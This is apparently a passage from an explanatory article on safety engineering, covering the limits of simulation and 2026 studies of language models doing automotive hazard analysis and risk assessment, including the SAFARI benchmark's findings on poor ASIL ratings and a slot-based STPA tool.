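The most important of these limits is that a simulation cannot reveal hazards from things its model leaves out. A simulation of two aircraft will never produce a collision with a third, however many times an engineer runs it. A model in which every aircraft reports its position will not reveal the danger from a glider that does not. Incident reports may point to the missing glider, but many reporting schemes are voluntary and therefore incomplete. Engineers can also look for it with an environmental survey before they run the simulation.

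### Language models as assistants

Researchers have tested large language models on hazard analysis since at least 2023. *The Competence Shadow* (2026), a paper on AI assistance in safety engineering, cites studies of using ChatGPT for STPA and of performing HAZOP without human intervention. The models have changed so much that results from before 2025 are mainly of historical interest.

*SAFARI*, a more recent paper from September 2026, tests nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on one part of the work, hazard analysis and risk assessment for cars. The benchmark has 3,000 cases from industrial projects, with 1,000 of them in the test set. Certified safety engineers wrote the original analyses. Two engineers then reviewed each case and agreed on about 90% of the annotations, and a senior engineer settled the rest.

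All the cases concern the same malfunction, unintended drive force or torque from the car. The model receives this malfunction and a description of the situation, including the road, weather, speeds and other people present. It first describes the hazardous event, the hazard and the people at risk. It then rates severity, exposure and controllability, gives the ASIL, writes a safety goal and estimates how quickly the car must deal with the fault.

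#### Good descriptions, poor ratings

Another language model, Qwen3.6-Max, scored the written answers against the engineers' versions. The researchers checked 180 of its scores, which correlated strongly with those of human experts. Given three worked examples, the models scored at least 0.95 out of 1 for naming the people at risk.

The models did much worse at describing how the malfunction leads to the hazardous event in the given situation, with a best score of only 0.2 out of 1. The paper nevertheless describes them as generally good at producing hazardous events. Their descriptions may be plausible, but this score suggests that they often differ from the experts' reasoning in important ways. The paper's error analysis found that the models left out details of the situation that were critical to the hazard.

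The risk ratings were also unreliable. The best macro-F1 score for the ASIL was 0.261, from GPT-5.5. Macro-F1 combines missed cases and false alarms for each class and gives every class equal weight, so it is stricter than accuracy when one class is common. If 60% of cases were QM (no ASIL) and the rest were ASIL A, B or C, a program that always answered "QM" would be 60% accurate, but its macro-F1 would be only about 0.19.

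GPT-5.5 gave the correct ASIL in 41.5% of cases, and the most accurate model did so in 53.3%. A major source of error was misjudging controllability, or how easily people could avoid the harm. Rating controllability as C1 instead of C3 can lower an event from ASIL C to ASIL A.

The researchers also asked the models to write out their reasoning before answering. This improved the models' estimates of how quickly the car must deal with the fault but usually made their risk ratings worse. Across all nine models, the share of ASIL A, B and C events wrongly classed as QM rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. For ASIL C, the highest level in the benchmark, it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. A reviewer should therefore not accept a low rating just because the model explains it in detail.

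*SAFARI* does not show whether a language model can find a deviation that a team has missed. Every case already includes the malfunction, so a model could get a perfect score without ever identifying one itself, such as a brake acting too late. The benchmark also covers only one malfunction, so a model's performance on errors in perception or decisions could be quite different.

#### Giving the model a form to complete

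*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes an STPA tool that divides the work between a language model and an ordinary program. The model proposes the losses, the hazards and the control structure. The program then creates one slot for every combination of controller, control action and kind of unsafe action. The model must describe an unsafe action in each slot or explain why the slot does not apply. The program also creates a constraint slot for each unsafe action the model describes.

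This prevents the model from skipping a prompt. For three controllers with two actions each, the program creates 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 slots. The same idea would work for HAZOP, with one slot for each combination of parameter and guideword.

It does not make the analysis complete, though. If the model leaves out a fourth controller, such as a remote assistant with two possible actions, its eight slots never appear. The model may also write "not applicable" for a combination that is dangerous in an unusual situation. A person who knows the system should check the control structure before the program creates the slots, then check the rejected combinations as well as the hazards.

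#### Testing whether a model finds missed hazards

A suitable test would use an unpublished design, because if researchers used a car like the one in the Cruise collision, the model might repeat what it had learned from articles about the accident. Two groups of engineers would analyse the design, one with the model and one without, under the same conditions as in a comparison of methods. Experts would then count the correct hazards, the missed ones and the impossible ones.

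Engineers who start from a language model's long, plausible draft may spend their time correcting it and overlook what it leaves out. A team can reduce this risk by writing its own deviations before consulting the model, which would also give it a record of which hazards the model added.
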